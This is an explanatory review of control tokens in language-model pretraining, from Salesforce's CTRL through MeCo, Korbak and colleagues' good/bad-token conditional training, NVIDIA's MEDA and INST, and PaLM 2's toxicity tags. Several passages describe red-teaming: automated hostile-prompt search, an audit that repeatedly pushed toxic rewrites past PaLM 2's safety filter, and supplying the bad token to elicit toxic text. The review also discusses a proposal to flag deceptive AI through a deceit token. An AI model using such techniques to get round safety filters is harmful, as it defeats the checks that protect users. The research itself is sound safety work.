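# Control tokens in pretraining, from CTRL to PaLM 2's toxicity tags

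## How control tokens work, and Salesforce's CTRL

A control token is a label in a language model's training text that marks some property of that text, such as its source, quality or toxicity. The model learns to predict the text given the label. A user can later put the label in front of a prompt to get text of that kind, or block the label so that the model does not produce it. Developers usually add these labels during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The best-known early example is CTRL, which Salesforce's research group released in 2019 with labels that mostly named the source of a text. Other teams have since labelled text by whether it meets a human preference, and Google labelled part of PaLM 2's training text by toxicity. These later labels turned a method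 for choosing a style into a candidate method for alignment, which means making a model behave as people want.

### From p(x) to p(x | c)

A language model gives a text x a probability by going through it token by token and multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the real text as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, which for one text is

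L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and which the developers add up over the whole dataset. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.7 on that token, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. To generate text, the model draws a token from its own predictions, appends it, and repeats.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, kept this procedure and added one variable. Every training text comes with a control code c, their name for a control token, and the model learns the probability of the text given the code:

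p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

Using a control code doesn't require changing the network's architecture. The code is a token at the front of the sequence, and every later position can attend to it like any earlier token. Since even the first word depends on the code the user chose, the model can generate the requested kind of text without any other prompt.

### Why a label steers

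Pretraining text is a mixture of sources, and a model without labels has to infer from the context which source it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. In words, with c standing for the source:

p(next | context) = Σ_c p(next | context, c) · p(c | context)

The first factor describes how text from source c would continue, and the second is the probability of that source given the context. A network need not compute the two factors separately, but the identity holds for the distribution it is learning to imitate. The second factor is a problem because whoever writes the context controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit make Reddit a more probable source, which makes the continuation more like Reddit text. If the user supplies c, the prediction no longer depends on the second factor.

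An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a hostile prompt raises the probability of a toxic source to 0.6. Suppose also that after this prompt the next word is a slur with probability 0.3 in toxic text and 0.01 in all other text. The unlabelled model then predicts a slur with probability

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.184

while a model given the label "non-toxic" predicts it with probability 0.01, about an eighteenth as much.

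The 0.01 figure is a best case because it assumes the model has learned how non-toxic text continues after this prompt, and training offers few chances to learn that. Labels in the training data are mostly accurate, so a non-toxic label rarely precedes a hostile passage. Exceptions include news reports that quote abuse and passages the classifier misjudged. The model has to extrapolate from these few examples, and it may give the hostile words more weight than the label.

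The loss function is another reason for doubt, because a label lowers the loss only where it adds information that the preceding text lacks. It adds a lot at the first word of a document, but five hundred words into a Reddit thread the source is already obvious, so training does little to make the model keep using the label. Control tokens should therefore work best with no prompt or a neutral one, and worst with a long context that conflicts with the label.

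### What Salesforce built

CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, and Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 GB of text. When they released it, they called it the largest publicly available language model. The text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news archives, posts from 45 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) and OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Nobody had to annotate the text because the team made the control codes from information that came with it, such as the star ratings of reviews and the addresses of web pages.

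Salesforce's researchers joined CTRL's training data into one stream and cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens. Each sequence came from a single domain and began with the code for that domain, so even a passage from the middle of a novel began with the code Books. All other codes went into the stream where they applied, often at the start of a document.

Most codes are plain words that stand for a source. Horror stands for the subreddit r/nosleep, Legal for r/legaladvice, and Diet for r/keto. The paper gives pairs of samples generated from the same prompt with different codes. With the prompt "A knife", Horror produced "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front", followed by a scream and a weeping spider. Reviews produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and remarks on cutting up meat.

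Users can also combine codes, for example by following Reviews with "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0. In the published samples, a rating of 5.0 led to praise for a hair product, and 1.0 led to complaints about a flimsy phone case. The team also tried combinations that were not in the training data, such as translation codes inside the Diet domain, which produced alternating English and German sentences about losing weight.

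The most flexible codes were URLs. Each OpenWebText page in the training data began with its URL, so the model could learn how the parts of a URL relate to the text that follows. Users could then prompt the model with URLs for pages that don't exist. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN URLs that differed only in the year, each for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014, and Donald Trump for 2018.

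### Running the model backwards: source attribution

Because CTRL gives the probability of a text under each code, Bayes' rule turns it into a tool for asking which code best fits a given text:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The user scores the text under each domain code, multiplies each score by a prior probability p(c) for that domain, and ranks the results. Keskar and colleagues gave every domain the same prior because they found that using each domain's share of the training data favoured the largest domains too heavily.

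This makes the second factor of the mixture formula, p(c | context), explicit. A model trained without labels has to form a similar estimate implicitly, but its estimate would reflect the real proportions of the data rather than a uniform prior.

Small edits to the text can change the rankings. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, ranked first, and r/conspiracy left the top three. The opposite claim, that global warming is real, also has r/science among its top sources, since people who argue about a statement tend to repeat it. Attribution measures how strongly each domain's code is associated with the wording, and the paper warns that it does not measure whether a statement is true.

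The same limit applies when the model generates text from a control code. A Wikipedia code steers it toward text that resembles Wikipedia, and that text will be accurate or polite only to the extent that resembling Wikipedia makes it so.

### How often the codes worked

Keskar and colleagues printed samples but did not measure how often a control code produced the intended kind of text. The first measurements came from researchers proposing rival methods. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues proposed a way to steer an existing model without retraining it. A small classifier scores the text for the wanted topic or sentiment, and at each step the method adjusts the model's internal activations to raise that score. They applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with no control codes, and used CTRL as a baseline.

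Human annotators, who did not know which system had written each text, judged 50.0% of CTRL's samples to be on topic, compared with 56.0% for the new method and 11.1% for plain GPT-2. CTRL did best on sentiment, with 76.7%, compared with 70.0% for the new method and 19.3% for plain GPT-2. The annotators rated CTRL's text about as fluent as the new method's or slightly more so.

These are small samples, 100 texts for topic and 30 for sentiment, and the comparison was not quite even. Only five of the seven test topics had a matching code in CTRL, which also produced a single sample per prompt, while the rival method generated several and kept the best. Still, the codes clearly did something, and they were far from dependable. The average also hides a wide spread:

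| Topic | Code used | CTRL samples judged on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christianity | 100% |
| Politics | Politics | 50% |
| Science | Science | 40% |
| Computers | Technologies | 35% |
| Legal | Legal | 25% |

Part of the spread may come from what the codes mean. The Legal code refers to a forum where people describe quarrels with landlords and neighbours, and an annotator looking for law might not find much in such a post. The sentiment test has a similar problem. CTRL's training data included star ratings only on product reviews, so the model's code for "positive" was also a code for "review".

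For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had several models complete them, and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a widely used toxicity classifier. They ran CTRL with two control codes, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia. With no prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the web code or any of the three GPT models tested. With toxic prompts, this advantage nearly disappeared. Over 25 completions per prompt, the worst score averaged 0.71 with the Wikipedia code and 0.73 with the web code, and the probability of at least one toxic completion was 82% and 85%, respectively.

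The prompts averaged under twelve tokens, so even a short context could outweigh the code. The Wikipedia code labels the source of text rather than its toxicity, and a code that marked clean text directly might be harder to outweigh. But the result is what one would expect if the ideal figure in the worked example seldom holds for hostile prompts.

### Source labels in later pretraining: MeCo

Interest in source labels returned in 2025, this time because they can make pretraining more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, by Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton (2025), introduced MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, the domain part of each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, appears before the text. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents come without addresses. The loss covers only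 the document's own tokens because, in early trials, training the model to predict the label too slightly hurt later performance.

CTRL's users always had to supply a code, and the cooldown removes that need. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses on throughout training and then tested the model without them, it averaged 50.3 across ten question-answering and reasoning tasks, compared with 55.7 for standard pretraining. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's score, so MeCo used a third less data. Each score comes from a single training run, but repeating the last tenth of the standard run on different data changed its average by only about 0.1, so a one-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

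Other groups have also found a gain, but only under some conditions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's improvement with their own data and tests. They found an improvement when they mixed in 10% unlabelled text throughout training. With full URLs as labels, training on 60 billion tokens then matched training on 100 billion without labels. The benefit appeared when the prompt contained five solved examples but almost disappeared with none.

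In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings from artificial grammars. Half the strings had labels identifying the grammar rules that produced them. When tested without labels and given the first five tokens of a string, a model that had never seen labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and a model trained with the full set of labels 0% of the time. Given 25 tokens, they scored 82% and 83%. The mixture formula helps to explain this. A model that receives c during training gets better at estimating p(next | context, c) but worse at estimating p(c | context). This weakness matters less with a long prompt, which contains more evidence about c.

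The meaning of the labels seems to matter little for the saving in data. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, one string per site, and the average stayed at 56.7, so it was enough that the labels grouped documents together. How finely they group documents does matter. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a quality score in fine steps sped up training about as much as URLs did, while the same score rounded to three levels didn't speed it up at all. Developers of large models have taken up the practice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes training examples that each begin with their content type, language, domain and source.

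Meaning matters much more for steering. The site factquizmaster.com doesn't exist, but a user can guess what it would contain, and the model can make a similar inference from the parts of the name. Neither could infer anything from a new random string. Gao and colleagues put invented addresses like this in front of their test questions. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

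Real web addresses could raise or lower the MeCo model's accuracy. With no address and no solved examples, it scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the same questions raised the score to 60.9%, while adding the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. A source label can thus affect how often a model is right as well as how it sounds, presumably because some sources are right more often than others.

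Topic labels make a useful contrast. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues they did not speed up training at all, yet they steered the output well. The same paper describes a way to turn a label up. The model makes each prediction twice, once with the label and once without, and the method pushes the result further along the difference between the two:

score = score(no label) + γ · [score(label) − score(no label)]

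The scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Setting γ to 1 is the same as using the label normally, and Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. In the invented example above, a γ of 1.5 would cut the slur's probability from 0.01 to about 0.002, if all other words are counted as one outcome. The method can only amplify a difference that the label already makes, so it helps little when a hostile prompt leaves the label with little effect.

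Gao and colleagues also tested toxicity by scoring 4,096 samples from each model with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org lowered the average score of the standard model, which was trained without address labels, and lowered the MeCo model's score considerably more. The models generated text either from nothing or from the address alone. CTRL's Wikipedia code had also done well without a further prompt, but toxic prompts removed most of its advantage, and the MeCo experiments included no such prompts.

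## Conditional training on human preferences: Korbak and colleagues

CTRL's control codes came with the text, but quality labels don't, so a person or program has to judge the text first. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used automatic scorers and only two labels, a good token and a bad token. CTRL's Wikipedia code could make output polite only as a side effect, whereas the good token directly marks text that the scorer counts as polite.

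### Labelling every sentence

The scorer is a reward function R, which takes a piece of text and returns a number, higher for better text. The team prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They split each document into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in computer code.
2. They computed the reward of each segment.
3. They put a good token in front of a segment if its reward reached a threshold t, and a bad token if it did not.
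4. They left the token off a random 1% of segments.

The model then learned to predict the whole sequence, control tokens included. For a document with segments x¹ … xⁿ and tokens c¹ … cⁿ, the loss is

L = −log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

which splits into two sums:

L = −Σᵢ log p(cⁱ | all earlier text) − Σᵢ log p(xⁱ | cⁱ, all earlier text)

The first sum trains the model to predict, from the text so far, whether the next sentence will be good or bad. This prediction is the factor p(c | context) in the mixture formula, and MeCo's loss omits it. The second sum is CTRL's loss with a label for every sentence.

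Because the model learns to predict the control tokens as well as the text, it would tend to produce a bad token by itself when a bad sentence is likely to come next, such as after a paragraph of insults, and then continue with bad text. Korbak and colleagues therefore started each text with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step. They also blocked further good tokens in prose, but in Python they let one appear before each new line and deleted it afterwards.

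The unlabelled 1% slightly improved Korbak and colleagues' measure of general capability, with almost no loss of alignment. They guess that this is because ordinary text has no control tokens, so a model trained only on labelled sentences is poorly prepared for it.

They also report that labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. A likely reason is that sentence-level labels provide examples of a good token followed by good text in a bad context, which document-level labels rarely do. Every decent reply to an insult in a forum thread is one such example.

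### Why keep the bad text?

The obvious alternative is to delete the bad text and train on the rest. In theory the two methods aim at the same result. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good)

and with a hard threshold p(good | x) is either 1 or 0. The right-hand side is then the original distribution of text with the bad segments cut out and the others scaled up. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes conditional training in these terms, as a direct approximation of p(x | good). A perfect model given the good token would begin a text exactly as a perfect model trained only on good segments would. Any case for keeping the bad text has to rest on what an imperfect model learns from it.

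Korbak and colleagues argue that a model learns a good deal from bad text, which still contains grammar, facts and argument. The bad token lets the model learn these without learning to imitate the text. High-quality text is already scarce, and earlier work had found that heavy filtering damages a model's abilities. Less varied data can also make a model less robust and strengthen social biases.

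Conditional training has a close parallel in reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on recordings of video games and simulated robots, with the total reward the player went on to collect inserted before each action. At test time the user supplies a high total, and the network produces the kind of action that tended to precede high rewards. The good token works the same way, except that the reward is reduced to a single bit.

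Chen and colleagues also tried the equivalent of deletion, imitating only the best part of the recordings. On eight robot datasets with plentiful data, the two approaches did about equally well, averaging 56.1 for the decision transformer and 56.7 for imitating the best 10%. On Atari games, where they used only 1% of a large dataset, deletion did badly. In Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, though its runs varied widely, while imitating the best 10% scored 28.5 and imitating everything scored 138.9. Keeping poor examples seems to help when there are few good ones, as happens with a strict threshold.

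### Three tasks and five objectives

All the models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling laws of the time recommended for that size. Korbak and colleagues set three tasks, each with its own scorer:

- **Toxicity.** The reward was the negative of the probability that Detoxify, the toxicity classifier, gave to a sentence's being toxic. The threshold was strict. A sentence with one chance in a thousand of being toxic got the bad token.
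- **Personal information.** A detector counted e-mail addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and the like, along with names of people, places and organisations. One hit was enough for a bad token, so a sentence that merely named a city could get one.
- **Python style.** A checker counted violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python code.

No person rated any of the training text, so the human preferences of the title enter only through the design of these tools.

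The team compared standard pretraining with five objectives that use the reward and differ mainly in how they treat low-scoring text. The last two columns of the table give each model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning on each test.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
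| Standard pretraining | Learns it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Learns it after a bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average reward | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Pushes down the probability of its tokens | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Learns it with less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights it by how far the reward differs from a predicted reward | 66.0 | 72.7 |

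To measure alignment, the team drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and averaged their misalignment scores. On toxicity, standard pretraining scored 0.0141 and conditional training 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The conditional model's score was still falling when training ended. A weakness of the measure is that Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the samples, so a model that had learned to produce toxic text Detoxify misses would score as well as one that had become less toxic.

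Their main measure of capability was the distance from GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model. They sampled texts from GPT-3 and averaged

log [p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x)]

over them, so a lower figure means that the model assigns these texts probabilities closer to GPT-3's. This favours standard pretraining, since GPT-3 had learned the same way. Among the five objectives, conditional training was the only one that no other beat on both alignment and capability in any of the three tasks. It also slightly exceeded standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage.

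Conditional training did not give the best results on every task. Filtering gave a lower misalignment score on Python style. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, most of the objectives did worse than standard pretraining. Only filtering matched it, when each model had a hundred attempts per problem, and conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods. But filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other objective did on personal information and Python style. Unlikelihood training was very good at resisting hostile prompts on toxicity but was the worst of all the objectives on personal information.

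### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually fine-tune models after pretraining to correct bad behaviour. To compare this with using the reward throughout pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took the standard models at 50% and 90% of their training and used the reward only for the remainder. All the models therefore trained on about the same number of tokens.

On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. The model that had feedback for the second half of training reached 0.0018, and the one that had it for the last tenth reached 0.0023. Korbak and colleagues print "3.3B tokens" beside the last figure, but under their set-up that run used about 300 million. A tenth of the data is 0.33 billion tokens, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The second and third scores are about 1.4 and 1.8 times the first, which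 does not support the accompanying claim that pretraining with feedback was "two to three times more effective" than the short run. Korbak repeats both the figures and the claim in his thesis.

The model trained with labels from the start still did better than the fine-tuned models, and its lead was larger under adversarial prompting. On personal information, its score took ten rounds of attack to worsen to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one. Fine-tuning also used an unusually large share of the training budget, 10% or 50%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in other projects the team cites.

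The cause of the gap is less clear. The model trained with labels from the start saw them earlier but also saw far more of them, and the main comparison does not separate the two effects. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Adding labels late had another disadvantage, because the good and bad tokens were new to a model that had trained without them. Both alignment and capability dropped for the first 100 million training tokens after the labels were introduced, about a third of the short run.

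### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Scores for unprompted text are a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, where someone else writes the context. Korbak and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT, an instruction-following OpenAI model, to write hostile prompts. They started with a pool of such prompts and rated each by the average misalignment score of 512 replies from the model being tested. They then gave InstructGPT four prompts from the pool, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen, and had it write similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

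On toxicity and personal information, conditional training ended with average scores up to ten times lower than standard pretraining. But scores kept rising under every training objective and had not clearly plateaued after ten rounds. The authors concede that their models "are not completely aligned or safe in all deployment scenarios".

The results for the worst single prompts are more mixed than the averages. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the standard model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. On the other two tasks, the conditionally trained model did worse than the standard model, scoring 0.058 against 0.036 on personal information and 0.71 against 0.41 on Python style. The search found different prompts for each model, and the Python scores count violations in the prompt itself,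 so the scores are not directly comparable.

One prompt was a row of five numbered e-mail addresses, and another was a series of assignments on one line of code. Labels add the least information in contexts like these, where the text already leaves little doubt about what comes next. The good token also preceded these hostile prompts, though it would seldom have preceded such text in the training data.

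Another weakness is that the training loss also covers the sentences after bad tokens, so the model learns to write them. Korbak and colleagues present this as a strength, since the model learns from all the text without reproducing the worst of it. That holds only while the model is always given the good token. A company that runs the model on its own servers can ensure this, but anyone with a copy of the weights can supply the bad token instead.

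### The missing comparison with RLHF

By 2023 the leading alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a reward model trained on human judgements scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their models but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. RLHF was working well on much larger models by then, so the weak results may reflect their set-up more than the method. In their experiments, using labels from the start of pretraining beat supervised fine-tuning with the same scorers, but the results don't establish how conditional training compares with RLHF.

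There is a theoretical comparison in Korbak's thesis. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. With that penalty, the ideal result is the pretrained distribution reweighted by the reward:

p(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Conditional training also reweights texts, but it uses a cut-off, so the texts above the threshold keep their natural proportions. With a weak penalty, RLHF concentrates the model on the highest-scoring texts. A flawed reward function is most likely to be wrong about these texts, since a mistake in the function can give a text a high score. Korbak argues that nobody can be sure of having the right reward function, and that staying close to what people write is a useful safeguard.

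Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives this caution a theoretical basis. He proves that imitating only the choices that led to success, if done exactly, can never lower the success rate. The gain depends on how much the choices matter, and it can be small. In his example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. Picking at random and then imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always picking the better option would raise it to 50.5%. A sentence's toxicity depends heavily on the choice of words, which may be why the good token worked so well for toxicity.

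The guarantee applies only to success as the scorer defines it. Russo also shows that a hand-made criterion, such as a threshold on a finer reward, can speed up improvement or worsen results on the true objective, depending on how closely the criterion matches that objective. A detector that penalises the name of a city does not closely match what people mean by privacy.

### The case for relying on it

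*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a post by Dearnaley (2023) on the forum LessWrong, makes an enthusiastic case for the method. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. If the results carry over to larger models and more abstract behaviour, he argues, the main task in making a model unlikely to deceive is to build a classifier for deceit in human writing. That should be easier than catching a deceptive AI, because the people who wrote the training text were not adapting to the classifier. A developer could then block the deceit token, as Korbak and colleagues blocked the bad one. The probability that the model gave the token before the block could also serve as a warning of deceit.

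The warning light is an attractive idea, and the first sum in the loss would make it possible, but Dearnaley's argument depends mostly on its condition. A single sentence is enough to reveal insults, phone numbers or badly spaced code, but often not deceit, since the same sentence can be honest or a lie depending on what the writer knew.

Dearnaley himself lists several limits. Developers have to name the categories of bad behaviour in advance, and a system much more capable than people might invent new ones. Classifiers are vulnerable to carefully chosen inputs, so skilled jailbreaking would probably still work. Any change to the labels also requires another round of pretraining, which Castillo and colleagues later gave as a reason to replace the good and bad tokens with a large vocabulary of features.

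In his thesis, Korbak makes the more modest claim that conditional training is one layer among several and gives later fine-tuning and RLHF a better starting point. He also doubts that a single number can represent what people want. He notes that in two well-known studies, pairs of human raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

The other reservation is that the models were small. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters, and these models could neither hold a conversation nor carry out a harmful request. Labels on whole documents, at least, have worked in much larger models. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put quality labels or short written critiques in front of training documents for models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. This improved the models' mathematics and coding, though their aim was to improve capability rather than alignment. Korbak and colleagues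 could point to one larger follow-up on alignment, PaLM 2, for which Google had added control tokens for toxicity to a fraction of the pretraining text.

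## Toxicity tags in Google's PaLM 2

Google used toxicity labels in pretraining PaLM 2, a commercial model released in May 2023 that was far larger than the ones Korbak and colleagues had trained. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Khorramrouz, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google added special tokens marking toxicity to a small fraction of the pretraining data. Google based the tokens on a fixed version of the Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier built by its Jigsaw unit. This account relies on other papers that discuss Google's technical report, and none of them gives a figure for how much the tags reduced toxicity.

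Korbak and colleagues call Google's results good. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open research problems, credits Google with showing that conditional training works in larger models and that labelling a fraction of the documents was enough for "drastically reducing toxicity". Both statements summarise Google's own result, so they add no independent evidence.

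The review also contrasts this result with the earlier finding that feedback throughout pretraining is critical. The two results may be compatible, because a small fraction of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. One per cent of a trillion tokens is ten billion, about three times the training set of Korbak's models. If Google spread the tagged text evenly through pretraining, PaLM 2 was also trained on tags from the start.

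Khorramrouz and colleagues ran an outside audit of PaLM 2, but it doesn't show whether the tags worked. They gave the model a sentence about a social group, told it to make the sentence more toxic, fed the answer back with the same instruction, and repeated this until Google's safety filter blocked the exchange. In 70,477 of 75,960 runs, at least one more-toxic version got past the filter. The audit tested the safety ratings that Google's service attached to prompts and answers. It didn't compare PaLM 2 with a version trained without tags, and a model's answers to requests for abuse are weak evidence of how often it is abusive unasked. At most, the audit shows that PaLM 2 could still write toxic text, which is expected of a model trained on such text.

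### What another team would need to know

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024), which presents an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, lists what Google disclosed about PaLM 2's data. It found that Google did not specify a toxicity threshold or the unit of text it scored, gave no details on removing toxic text, and said too little about the control tokens for others to reproduce the method.

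The unit of scoring matters because a text can score differently whole than in pieces. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) scored ten documents both ways with the Perspective API. One document scored 0.09 whole, but its 2,000-character pieces averaged 0.21. If the threshold fell between those scores, the choice of unit would determine the tag.

The threshold determines both how many texts get a toxic tag and what the tag means. In the corpus that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, about 4% of samples scored 0.5 or higher, while 26% scored 0.2 or higher. The score is meant as a probability, so a team that chose 0.2 instead of 0.5 would tag about six times as many texts as toxic, most of which the classifier had rated more likely harmless than toxic.

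Without details on removal, nobody can separate the effect of the tags from that of deletion. If Google deleted the worst text first, the toxic tag would mark only the milder toxic text that remained. The method also leaves many choices open, such as the number of tags, their position, whether the loss covers them, and which tag goes in front of a user's prompt. MeCo's developers and Korbak's team, for example, made opposite choices about the loss.

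### NVIDIA's MEDA and INST

In February 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA published the openly described experiment closest to PaLM 2's toxicity tagging. They cut a corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly web pages, into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with the Perspective API. They labelled samples scoring at least 0.5 as toxic and those below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled.

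The team tried two kinds of label. MEDA puts a number in front of the text, and INST puts a sentence there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." MEDA's label had only two values, "toxicity: 0.1" for every non-toxic sample and "toxicity: 0.5" for every toxic one, although the paper describes the number as the raw score. When the team used the true scores to two decimals instead, the chance of toxic output fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two-value version in the same comparison. (The main results give 50% for what seems to be the same model.) This is probably because each exact score appears in far fewer examples. Fine-grained quality scores had sped up training more than coarse ones, but a label for steering apparently needs many examples of each value.

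Both methods labelled 90% of the toxic samples. MEDA labelled half of the non-toxic samples, and INST labelled 90% of them. About 79% of all samples had no label under MEDA, compared with 65% under INST. The team trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 and 150 million samples, or roughly 190 and 300 billion tokens. They also trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model with INST. As another baseline, they filtered the data by replacing toxic samples with non-toxic ones.

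For the test, each model continued every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For MEDA and INST, the non-toxic label came before the prompt.

| Parameters | Training samples | Standard pretraining | Filtering | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 96 million | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 357 million | 150 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
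| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 150 million | 0.35 | 0.28 | – | 0.11 |

Averaged over the four smaller models, the reduction was 54% for MEDA and 61% for INST, compared with 17% for filtering. In the largest model, the INST reduction was 69.5%. Almost all of the MEDA and INST reductions depended on supplying the label. Without it, the smaller MEDA and INST models improved on standard pretraining by only 5% to 13%, less than filtering did.

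Wording probably explains little of INST's lead over MEDA. In the smallest configuration, MEDA scored 0.14 to INST's 0.15 when the team also gave MEDA labels to 90% of the non-toxic samples.

In another variation, the team cut INST's labels back to about 7.5% of all samples. In the 357-million-parameter models, the reduction in toxicity shrank from about 60% to 37% and 27%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it was still 60% and 51%. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results make it plausible that tagging a small fraction of the data was enough for a model as large as PaLM 2.

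Training with toxicity labels had little measured effect on general performance. On five tests of text completion, language understanding and common sense, the labelled models' average accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of standard pretraining in every configuration. The biggest drop was from 54.4% to 53.7%, while the largest model's average rose from 64.9% to 65.3%. But the team ran these tests without the labels. The only test of usefulness with a label was writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, where average scores rose slightly. The effect of a permanent non-toxic label on usefulness is therefore still largely unknown.

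The toxicity results have gaps too. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, as in Korbak's experiments. The paper also gives one average over all the prompts, so it doesn't show how well the labels worked on toxic prompts. Such prompts had nearly eliminated the advantage of CTRL's Wikipedia code. And as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who supplies the toxic label instead of the non-toxic one gets toxic text.

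### Labels against fine-tuning

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity more than control tokens did. The finding appears to come from a comparison Gehman and colleagues ran on GPT-2. OpenAI had pretrained that model without toxicity labels, so the tokens could only be added during further training, whereas Google and NVIDIA included them in the pretraining data. Korbak's team found that introducing labels late initially made a model worse, so the older result is weak evidence about labels present from the start.

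NVIDIA's own comparison had the opposite result. INST cut the chance of toxic output by 60%, while SGEAT, a method that fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text the model itself has generated, had cut it by 38% in a model of the same size trained on the same corpus. The two figures come from separate papers with separate baselines, and Jigsaw may have updated the classifier in between.

Fine-tuning still has a practical advantage, because a developer can redo it when standards change without repeating the pretraining. Solaiman and Dennison used only 80 written answers to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. Toxicity scores fell, with the largest drop in the largest model, and most capability scores stayed within 1% of the original.

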